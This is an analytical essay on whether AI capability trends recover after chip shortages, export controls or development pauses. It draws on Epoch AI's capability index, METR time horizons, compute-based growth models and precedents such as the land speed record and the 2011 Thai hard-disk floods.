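# Do AI capability trends rebound after supply shocks and interruptions?

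## What counts as a rebound, and how AI progress is measured

AI developers depend on a few inputs that can run short, mainly specialised chips, memory and money. A supply shock is a sudden fall in one of these inputs, or in its growth. An interruption is a period in which development or access stops for any reason. What happens to AI capability afterwards affects how well anyone can forecast the technology and what a government can expect to gain by withholding chips from another country.

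The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet the best Chinese models have stayed only months behind the frontier (the most capable models publicly known at a given date). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, put the average gap between 2023 and late 2025 at seven months. That could be read as a recovery, a lasting handicap, or a sign that the controls barely mattered. All three readings fit the facts, because no one can observe how Chinese developers would have progressed with free access to chips. That hypothetical progress is called the counterfactual path, and every claim about a rebound is partly a claim about it.

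### What developers use compute for

AI chips carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Compute is the amount of calculation, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and developers use it for training, experiments and serving users. Training sets the billions of internal numbers, or parameters, that make up a model. Experiments are mostly smaller runs that help researchers choose methods for the main training run. Serving means running the finished model each time someone sends it a request, which takes more compute when the model reasons at length before answering.

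A loss of chips can reduce any of these uses. If a developer limits users' access and protects training, its next model may be as good as planned, and the shock won't show up in any capability measure. If it protects paying customers and cuts experiments instead, the damage will probably appear later, in models that lack the methods it never tested.

Algorithmic progress, which lets the same compute produce a more capable model, can make up for some of the missing chips. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) treat it as a multiplier on training compute and estimate that the multiplier grows about 3.5-fold a year. If its methods keep improving at that rate, a developer with a third of a rival's training compute would match the rival's result about ten and a half months later (log 3 / log 3.5 ≈ 0.88 years). For example, Epoch AI estimates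 that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly a sixth of that for its V3 model, and the March 2025 version of V3 scores well above GPT-4.

Algorithmic progress can substitute for compute only to a limited extent. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, the pace of algorithmic progress depends on the compute used for experiments, so a chip shortage slows it too. Rivals with plenty of chips also improve their methods, so algorithmic progress does more to help a developer regain its earlier level of capability than to help it catch up with them.

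A shortage can occur without a supply shock if demand grows faster than supply. If manufacturers double their output of AI chips, as they did the year before, but buyers want four times as many, prices rise and deliveries take months. Total compute has still doubled on schedule, so there is no particular reason to expect a dip in the best models. But a small laboratory outbid by richer ones may get fewer chips than it did the year before. Export controls can also produce a local shock, because one country's share of world output can drop while that output keeps growing. Whether a shortage counts as a supply shock therefore depends on whose supply is being measured.

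### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a developer gains 15 points a year on a capability index, stops completely for six months, and then resumes. If points are counted from the start of the halt, its counterfactual level three years later is 45, the number of points it would have gained without the halt.

In a full recovery, the developer gets back to 45. With a constant lag, it grows at its old rate again but stays six months behind, at 37.5. With a widening lag, it grows more slowly, so the gap keeps increasing. At 12 points a year, for example, it reaches only 30. In an overshoot, it ends above 45.

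| Outcome | Growth after the halt (points a year) | Points after three years | Position against the counterfactual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 18 | 45 | level |
| Constant lag | 15 | 37.5 | 6 months behind |
| Widening lag | 12 | 30 | 12 months behind |
| Overshoot | 20 | 50 | 4 months ahead |

Full recovery requires a period of growth faster than the old rate, here 18 points a year for two and a half years. A developer that only returns to its old growth rate stays 7.5 points below its old trend permanently, even though its curve looks normal.

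The outcomes also take a long time to tell apart. One year after the start of the halt, the developer has 6 points with the widening lag, 7.5 with the constant lag, 9 on the way to full recovery and 10 on the way to an overshoot. Distinguishing them would require a measurement accurate to about one point, and real measurements are less accurate than that.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers usually measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI finds that models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, so a benchmark may stop measuring improvement before a shock and its aftermath are over.

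The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. If some models have been tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, their results show how much harder the new one is. This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

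Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Each benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and about 35 on WeirdML, a machine-learning test of the same difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores.

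The index's scale is arbitrary: Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, finds that estimated capability rises in a roughly straight line over time, even though the calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so "points a year" is a usable unit.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scores 157.3 in data from Epoch AI, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. That five-point interval is wider than the spread of the four outcomes in the example above, which lie within four points of each other after a year.

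Scores also shift when Epoch AI adds new results and refits the index. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 soon after its release in December 2025, about two points below OpenAI's o3. In the September 2026 data, it scores 146.5, within a point of o3. The index may also overstate the capabilities of the leading Chinese models. Nearly all of them are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks.

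### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

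GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. GPT-5's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

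Time horizons grow by doubling, so a constant lag in months produces a growing gap in hours. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. A developer that stays 7.5 points behind where it would have been therefore has a time horizon about 2.8 times shorter. If its horizon would have been 2 hours, it is instead about 42 minutes. After a year of growth at 15 points a year, the figures are 16 hours and 5.7 hours. The lag is still six months, but the shortfall in hours is roughly eight times larger.

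Growth rates in this measure are more trustworthy than levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, recalculated the trend to include the uncertainty in human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

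Equal multiples of task length are also not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A developer that made the easier increase just after an interruption would seem to rebound sharply without having done anything unusual.

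The older tasks also no longer measure the best models well, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours on that set unreliable. The November 2026 update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on work that needed judgment, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A rebound in coding scores may therefore be weak evidence of a rebound in other kinds of work.

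### Reading a gap in months

The gap between a trailing country or company and the leader is the number of months between the release of the trailing actor's best model and the earlier date when the leader passed that model's score. On a plot of every model's score against its release date, the gap is the length of the horizontal line between those two points.

Kimi K3 scored 157.3 points in July 2026. American models reached that level on 5 March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6, so the gap is a little over four months. Epoch AI calculates this gap for every day on record and counts two models as level if their scores are within one point. The same rule gives a gap of between just under three months and just over five when applied to the two ends of the interval around Kimi K3's score, with the American scores held fixed.

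The gap grows by a day each day until the trailing side releases a better model, and then drops at once. On the day before Kimi K3 came out, the gap by the same rule was about seven months. Anyone who quotes a single date can pick one just before or just after such a drop, so averages over a long period are much better evidence.

A large advantage of measuring in months is that the gap depends only on which of two models is better, and a ranking can be right even when the units of capability are uneven. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so one point may be a small step in one part of a scale and a big one in another. If Lewis is right, "15 points a year" is an unreliable quantity. Counterfactual paths have the same problem, because extending an old trend into the future assumes that the units stay the same size.

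### An actor's own path and its distance from rivals

Recovery can mean that an actor returned to the path it would have followed without the shock or interruption, or that it caught up with its rivals. Whether an actor recovered can depend on which definition is used, because its rivals' rate of progress also changes.

The frontier's rate of progress has changed. Epoch AI's fitted trends show it advancing by 6 ECI points a year with models that answer directly, and by 14 a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A developer that was level with the frontier in late 2024, and had just returned to an old growth rate of 6 points a year, would have been about seven months behind after one year, even though it had recovered relative to its own old trend. Conversely, a developer that is falling further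 behind the frontier can gain on a rival in worse trouble.

The same change of speed also makes it unclear how a developer would have progressed without the shock. Suppose a developer's score rose 6 points a year before a shock and 10 points a year for the two years after it, a gain of 20. The old trend would have produced a gain of 12, so the developer is 8 points ahead of it. But if the developer would otherwise have joined the shift to reasoning models and gained 14 points a year, it would have gained 28, so it is 8 points behind and the gap is still widening. Which comparison is fair depends on whether the speed-up was general. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no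 acceleration.

For China, the index has no trend from before the export controls to extend. The standard ECI data begin in January 2023, and the first Chinese model in them dates from June 2023, eight months after the controls began. The data do show the gap between China and the United States, and they imply that Chinese developers sped up too, since they stayed within months of an accelerating frontier. But they can't show whether those developers would have caught up if they had had the missing chips.

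## What economic and statistical models predict after a shortfall

Researchers can't observe how a developer would have progressed without an interruption, so they use models. Economic models describe how compute and research effort produce better AI. Statistical models leave out these causes and are used to test whether a series tends to return to its old trend after a bad year. The main economic model implies that a developer can recover almost completely from a halt within a few years, but only if its compute returns to the level it would have reached without the halt. If compute only starts growing again, the model implies that the developer never makes up the lost time.

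### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues built their model to forecast how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. It starts with an equation for the time horizon, Y:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

Here C is training compute and A is the algorithmic multiplier. Their product, effective compute, is the compute a training run would have needed with older methods. F can be any smooth function. Its important property is its elasticity, the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate this at 0.454, so doubling effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37%.

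Another equation describes how algorithms improve:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

E is the compute that developers use for experiments. The form is standard in the economics of research, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains the two exponents. When λ is below 1, parallel research efforts partly duplicate each other, so doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. β measures how much each improvement adds to the difficulty of finding the next.

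If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithms eventually follow a path whose growth rate is λ/β times that of compute. Progress slows when algorithms are ahead of this path, because further improvements become harder to find, and speeds up when they are behind it, because the supply of compute keeps growing. The model can therefore produce a rebound after a shortfall.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate. Under that assumption, time-horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. If compute grew half as fast, a time horizon that used to double every seven months would instead double every fourteen.

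The historical evidence for this is thin. OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at a steady rate from 2018 to 2025, and time horizons grew steadily from 2019, but any two steady trends are proportional to each other. OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year, and that growth would fit the time-horizon trend equally well. The time-horizon trend has also steepened. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's current fit gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, compared with seven months over the longer period. For the model to hold with the same elasticity, effective compute must have started growing about two thirds faster.

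Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model directly. Models in the same family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. If F is a power law, as the argument requires, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in each family. They checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, inferring most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope fitted the 30 data points well (R² = 0.906). The trend levelled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained Llama models of all sizes on the same text, so the ratio of data to parameters varied. Correcting for this raised R² to 0.949.

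That supports the equation for time horizons, although the evidence comes from only two families. It can't support the equation for algorithms, because the algorithms within each family are fixed. So the model's prediction of how quickly methods improve once experiments resume, which matters most for recovery, hasn't been tested directly.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information. In these projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. They forecast that models will complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because higher reliability takes more time to reach, so more of the progress has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

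The delay grows with each harder milestone. If the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, AI reaches 50% reliability on one-week tasks seven years late, rather than two years late as in the main forecast.

### What happens after a temporary halt

Whitfill and colleagues don't apply their model to a halt followed by a restart. The calculation here extends it to that case and is not one of their results. Rearranging the equation for algorithms and adding up over time gives

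$$A(t)^{\beta} \propto \int_{-\infty}^{t} E(s)^{\lambda}\,ds$$

If λ and β are both 1, the algorithmic multiplier is proportional to all the experimental compute a developer has ever used.

Suppose that compute triples every year and that a developer stops all experiments and training for a year. Call its accumulated experimental compute at the start of the halt 1 unit. At the restart the total is still 1 unit, when it would have been 3 without the halt, so the developer's algorithms are at 33% of the level they would otherwise have reached.

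The developer's recovery depends on what happens to compute. If compute returns immediately to its old trend, the developer adds 6 units over the next year, as it would have without the halt. It then has 7 units instead of 9, or 78%. After another year it has 25 instead of 27, or 93%. It never makes up the 2 missing units, but they soon stop mattering because, with compute tripling every year, two thirds of all the experimental compute ever used dates from the past twelve months.

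If compute instead resumes growing from the level where it stopped, everything stays exactly one year behind permanently, and the algorithms stay at 33% of their counterfactual level. If compute also grows more slowly than before, the lag widens.

| Compute after a one-year halt | Algorithms one year after restart | Algorithms two years after restart | Capability lag two years after restart |
|---|---|---|---|
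| Jumps back to its old trend | 78% | 93% | about 2 weeks |
| Resumes where it stopped, tripling yearly | 33% | 33% | 12 months |
| Resumes where it stopped, doubling yearly | 29% | 21% | 19 months |

The percentages are relative to the counterfactual path. The lag in the last column combines algorithms with training compute, so it is short when training compute jumps back to its old trend. With the elasticity of 0.454, the developer's time horizon would be 61% of its counterfactual length at the restart, 89% a year later and 97% after two years.

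An overshoot requires more compute than the old trend would have provided. If the developer used a third more experimental compute than planned in the first year after the restart, it would add 8 units instead of 6, and its algorithms would be as good as they would have been without the interruption. Using even more compute would put them ahead of that level.

The same equation covers a lasting loss of chips without a halt, which is closer to what export controls do. Suppose a developer loses two thirds of its compute, and what remains keeps tripling every year. After one year, its algorithms are at 56% of the level they would have reached without the loss. After two years they are at 41%, and they eventually approach 33%. The lag in capability starts at six months, because training runs shrink immediately, and grows towards twelve months as the lost experiments hold back the developer's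 algorithms. Someone who measured the lag in the first few months would see only about half of the eventual lag.

So the practical question after a halt is whether compute can jump back. If a developer pauses while chipmakers keep delivering, the chips are there when it restarts, a form of overhang (potential that builds up during a pause). A developer that has lost its supply has to rebuild it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives estimates of how long that takes:

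- Renting less than $30 million of chips takes almost no time.
- Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year.
- Building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years.
- Building a very large data centre or power plant, at $10 billion to $30 billion, takes two to three years.
- Building a new cutting-edge chip factory from scratch, at about $300 billion, takes four to five years.

A small laboratory can therefore return to its old trend soon after it regains money or access, but a country that has to build its own chip factories probably can't do so for years. Until then, the table's lower rows apply to it.

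The model understates the lag in one way and can overstate it in another. In the model, compute becomes capability instantly, whereas a real developer first has to train and test a new model, which adds months. The model also assumes that the developer must discover every method itself, but if only one developer halts, it can copy the methods that others keep publishing. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 17 of the methods in DeepSeek-V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed only five of them. The calculation is therefore a better guide to a worldwide halt than to a halt at one company.

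### Does algorithmic progress need compute?

In the main version of the model, experimental compute is the only input to research. If researchers could find better methods without much compute, a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress less than the table suggests.

Barnett's data seem to show this. They cover 36 methods used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with an estimate of the compute used for the paper that introduced each one. Many took very little compute. The experiments for the transformer, the design that most current language models use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, roughly 1/500,000 of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no FLOP, typically because they perform the same calculation more efficiently, though testing them could still require a lot of hardware for a short time.

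Limiting every researcher to eight Nvidia H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the methods, and so would limiting total compute to the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

The catalogue probably understates the need for compute. It includes only the experiments in the published papers, so it misses failed attempts and much of the later work needed to confirm that a method still works at large scale. It also covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Among methods that needed significant compute, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median method in 2028 will need around 10²⁴ FLOP,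 and Barnett accepts that caps at that level may slow progress. But researchers short of compute would probably run smaller experiments and drop failures earlier, and DeepSeek's efficiency gains may be an example of this.

A bigger problem is that the catalogue counts every method equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) find that most of the gains come from very few methods, which help mainly at large scale. Earlier research had estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models, these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Similarly, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that three widely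 used improvements together gave about a 3.5-fold gain on a small model.

The missing efficiency gains appear as models get bigger. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, transformers were about 8 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolated to the compute typical of 2017, the advantage is about 77 times. Measured in logarithms, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct at 2023 scale.

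These results are compatible with Barnett's. The transformer took little compute to discover, but it benefits developers with a lot of compute far more. A chip shortage may therefore do little to stop researchers from finding new methods and still take away most of the benefit. Better methods can make up for only some of the missing chips, which makes the return of compute even more important for recovery. Once compute returns, developers immediately benefit more from the methods they already know.

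### How much slower would research be?

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a forecasting model in which progress depends on coding labour, judgment about which experiments to run, and the compute to run them. It estimates from interviews and surveys that ten times the experimental compute yields about 2.5 times the research effort. By that estimate, a laboratory that lost two thirds of its experimental compute would lose only about 35% of its research effort.

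In the equation for algorithms, this corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. If β is also 0.4, the long-run growth rate of algorithms doesn't change, but they recover more slowly from the one-year halt. When compute jumps back to trend, algorithms reach only 52% of their counterfactual level after one year and 67% after two, compared with 78% and 93% in the earlier case. This is because, when research depends less on compute, the large experiments after the restart count for less relative to the smaller ones the developer missed. The capability lag after two years is still only about two months, as long as training compute is back on trend.

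Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version of their model that includes human researchers. Labour gets a weight of 0.67 and experimental compute 0.33, so ten times the compute yields about 2.1 times the research effort, close to the AI Futures figure. Halving compute growth still cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%, because training compute has its full effect however the research is done and staff numbers grow too slowly to make up the difference.

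A laboratory could, in principle, respond to a compute shortage by hiring more researchers. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if replacement is easy and close to 0 if more of one input is useless without more of the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated it from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, but the results leave open whether researchers can replace chips. The estimate was 2.58 when research compute was counted in FLOP, which implies that they readily can, but roughly zero when it was counted as the number of near-frontier experiments the compute could run, which implies that they can't. The data are also poor, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute.

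For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at AI companies considered a 900-fold increase in research labour from AI. The main conclusion was that compute for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck, which suggests that extra AI labour may not make up for a chip shortage. A shortage would also reduce the supply of AI labour, because AI runs on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the compute for running models as a possible bottleneck on research, alongside the compute for experiments. Laboratories that rely more on AI agents for research would lose more of their research labour in a shortage.

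Stopping the growth of compute is a milder shock than removing compute, and it takes effect slowly. Under one set of assumptions, the AI Futures model predicts that AI will fully automate coding in 2030. Stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 delays this to 2039, but stopping it at the start of 2029 delays it only to March 2031, because most of the necessary compute is already in place by then.

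### Trend reversion and random walks

Statistical models need no theory of research. They treat capability, or the cost of a technology, as a series with steady growth and random shocks. In the simplest trend-stationary model, the series follows a fixed line:

$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t$$

Here μ is the yearly growth and e is that year's shock. A shock affects only the year in which it occurs, and the next value is expected to be back on the line. In a random walk with drift, each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

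$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The shocks, now written n, add up and never fade.

A developer that normally gains 15 points a year on a capability index might gain only 7.5 in a bad year. If its progress is trend-stationary, it should gain 22.5 points the next year and return to its old trend line. If its progress is a random walk, it should gain 15 points and stay 7.5 points below that line.

*Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series* (Nelson and Plosser, 1982) presents evidence that many economic series behave more like random walks than like trend-stationary series, which return to a stable path after a shock. Most economists had assumed that national output was trend-stationary, so that a recession was only a temporary dip. If the paper is right, an economy that returns to its normal growth rate after a recession may never regain the lost output.

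Technology costs seem to behave in a similar way. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost data on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. They made thousands of forecasts from past data, each based on the few years before it, and compared them with the actual costs. The random walk was more accurate on average than a fixed trend line, especially over short periods. Transistor costs, for instance, fell by about 39% a year, and a typical bad year set progress back by around six months, which is a permanent loss under the random walk model.

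Farmer and Lafond also found that a disappointing year is more likely to be followed by another than by a rebound. Some of this pattern may be an artefact, since averaging costs over each year can create it even in a pure random walk.

This is fairly strong evidence against assuming that technologies automatically return to their old trends, but much weaker evidence about chip shortages. The shocks in these data include every unexplained movement in cost, and few of them resemble the loss and later return of a key input. A series can also contain both temporary and permanent shocks. In *Unit Roots in Real GNP*, Christiano and Eichenbaum (1989) explain that any random-walk-like series can be divided into permanent and temporary parts in infinitely many ways, including some in which the permanent part is tiny. AI capability could therefore behave like a random walk overall and still recover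 fully from a particular shortage.

In the halt calculation from Whitfill and colleagues' model, capability returns to trend if and only if compute does. Predicting a rebound therefore requires knowing whether the supply of compute will return to its trend, which depends on factories, money and export rules.

Capability data can't settle the matter on their own, because the series are too short. Many of Farmer and Lafond's series had only 15 or 20 yearly points, and they considered most of their series much too short for the standard tests. Christiano and Eichenbaum had about four decades of data on American output, but a small change in their statistical model reversed the answer, and they thought that even a shock's effect five years later was unknowable. *Deterministic vs. Stochastic Trend in U.S. GNP, Yet Again* disputes that conclusion, but on the basis that tests can be informative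 over long spans. METR's time horizons go back only to models from 2019, and the standard ECI data only to 2023.

A rough calculation shows why a few years of data aren't enough to tell whether a series rebounds. Suppose one series recovers a quarter of any remaining shortfall each year, while another is a random walk. Five years after a shock, the first should still have about 24% of the shortfall and the second all of it. But if new shocks of a similar size arrive every year, the random walk could by then have drifted by more than twice the original shortfall, in either direction. A single episode is therefore very weak evidence, and AI has had only a few. Frequent model releases don't help much, because they only add measurements of the same episode.

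A change in the trend can also look like a random walk. In a test that assumes a single fixed trend, the speed-up that came with reasoning models would appear as a series of shocks that never faded.

Matching capability to compute would help, but few models have data on both. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the closed models from 2026 in the sample had a compute estimate. Changes to METR's test are another problem. Seven models were tested on both the original and revised versions, and the gaps between their time horizons, measured in doublings, were about 20% larger on the revised version. Combining the two sets of results without correcting for this could make the change of test look like a rebound. Costa estimates that detecting a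 10% distortion of this kind would take about 31 models tested on both versions.

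## Interruptions in other technologies

AI has had very few interruptions, so researchers have also looked at halts and shortages in other technologies. Much of the interest in these precedents comes from the overhang argument, an objection to pausing AI development.

Suppose every country banned progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifted the ban completely. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so developers could immediately train models with far more compute than before the ban. Capabilities might then rise very fast until they returned to their old trend. People would have less time to get used to each level of capability than if progress had been steady, and safety researchers would have less time to study it.

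In *Cruxes for overhang* by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Zach Stein-Perlman points out that a rebound requires the restriction to end suddenly and developers to be able to catch up. Stein-Perlman expects they could partly catch up, but doesn't know how far. A training run goes better if the developer completed one a tenth as large a year earlier. AI products also bring in the revenue, investment and staff that support the next generation of models. A pause would interrupt all of this.

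Cheaper chips would also provide only a small part of the missing compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. Performance per dollar therefore improved only about 1.3-fold a year. If it kept improving at that rate during a five-year pause, a developer with an unchanged budget could then buy about 4 times as much computing power as before, but the old trend would require nearly 100 times as much. To return to the trend at once, the developer would have to spend about 25 times as much as before the pause, so a full rebound depends on investors' willingness to fund that spending as well as on better chips.

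### The search for precedents

Jeffrey Heninger, also at AI Impacts, looked for other technologies in which an overhang had built up and found none (*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts, December 2023).

The search covered the 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database, most of which track the cost and output of a technology over time, and 21 case studies from an earlier AI Impacts project on sudden technological jumps. In several hundred graphs, Heninger looked for steady growth, then a halt, then rapid growth back to the old trend. A match counted only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had caused the halt and better inputs had driven the recovery. Heninger also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

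The closest match was the land speed record, the highest speed any vehicle has reached on the ground. Progress stopped abruptly in 1939 because of the Second World War. A car set a new record in 1947, but significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first took the record. Record speeds then rose extremely fast for two years, nearly reached the trend of the 1920s and 1930s, and stalled again.

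Engines matter to fast cars roughly as chips do to AI. They kept improving during the halt because engineers were developing jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. Few people were trying to break the land speed record, and even the most expensive cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. Heninger suggests that someone might have built a jet car sooner if the record had been more important.

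Optical fibre fits the expected curve better. Its performance levelled off, then rose rapidly to its old trend and stayed on it for at least another decade. However, the delay had a technical cause. Most new generations of fibre needed one significant design change, but the fourth needed three changes to work together, so it arrived late and brought a bigger improvement. Particle accelerators have a similar history. Their growth slowed when existing designs approached their limits and sped up after physicists invented new ones.

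Heninger excluded both technologies because no outside force had held them back. They still help in interpreting AI trends because they show that a new design can produce a rebound on its own. If AI capability surged after a chip shortage, the cause might be a new method that would have arrived anyway.

Heninger's example of a ban was Prohibition, which made alcohol illegal in the United States from 1920 to 1933. Industry in general became much more efficient during those years, so alcohol might have been much cheaper to make when the ban ended. Heninger couldn't find comparable cost data from before and after, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a big fall in cost. This is weak evidence, since the country was in the Depression.

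Heninger's search is good evidence that pauses followed by a full rebound are rare, but it is weak evidence of how often a rebound follows when the conditions for one exist. A graph is evidence against a rebound only if an outside force stopped the technology, its main input kept improving, and the restriction then ended. Heninger discusses only two cases that roughly fit. Land speed recovered most of the way, and Prohibition has no cost data. Many other graphs had pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but Heninger looked into causes only when a curve had the right shape, so it's unclear how many of those pauses had outside causes.

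### Why a rebound may not follow

Heninger offers three explanations, which are more speculative than the search. One is that temporary bans tend to last. The coalition that won the ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposes it has probably lost money and influence. Even when a ban ends, some restrictions usually remain. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt.

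A ban can also drive away money and talent. Investors might return quickly once it ended, but students would have chosen other careers and experienced researchers would have moved to other fields. And if AI developers stopped buying chips, chipmakers would have less reason to improve them. Jet engines kept improving without racing cars because racing cars were a negligible part of their market. AI, however, is a major market for graphics processors and the only one for Google's TPU chips.

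The point about lasting bans is about whether an interruption ends at all, so it has little bearing on a factory fire or a flood. Any long interruption could lead to a loss of money and talent, and that loss matters a lot if returning fully to trend takes 25 times the old budget.

Some readers objected that chips would keep getting cheaper even if AI development stopped, because they have many other uses. For example, demand from gamers funded years of improvement in graphics processors before researchers used them to train AlexNet, an image-recognition model, in 2012. But this objection weakens as AI's share of the chip market grows.

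Searching by eye for a complete return to trend can also miss partial recoveries. If a technology makes up half of its lost ground over several years, its curve may look like ordinary growth, especially when the data are noisy. People who use the overhang argument against a pause worry about dangerously abrupt progress, which could happen without a return to the old trend.

Another suggested precedent was the growth of the US Navy after the Washington Naval Treaty, which restricted warship building between the world wars. Heninger found tonnage data that seemed to show a rebound for the United States, and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. The data were too unreliable to settle the question, and a country at war builds many more ships whether or not a treaty has held it back.

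### Hard disks after the 2011 Thai floods

Most of these cases involve a technology that stops while its inputs improve. In a supply shock, an input becomes scarce. This happened to hard disks in October 2011, when floods hit the factories in Thailand that made a large share of the world's supply. According to figures from the research firm IHS in Evertiq's *HDD prices not to return to pre-flood levels until 2014* (2012), shipments fell by 29% in the last quarter of 2011, and the average price of a disk rose from $51 to $66. IHS expected production to recover completely by the third quarter of 2012, but prices to stay high until 2014.

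Backblaze, an online backup company that buys disks in bulk, reports in *Farming Hard Drives* that it paid 4.4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011. The price didn't return to that level until September 2013, though industry commentators had predicted a recovery within three months to a year.

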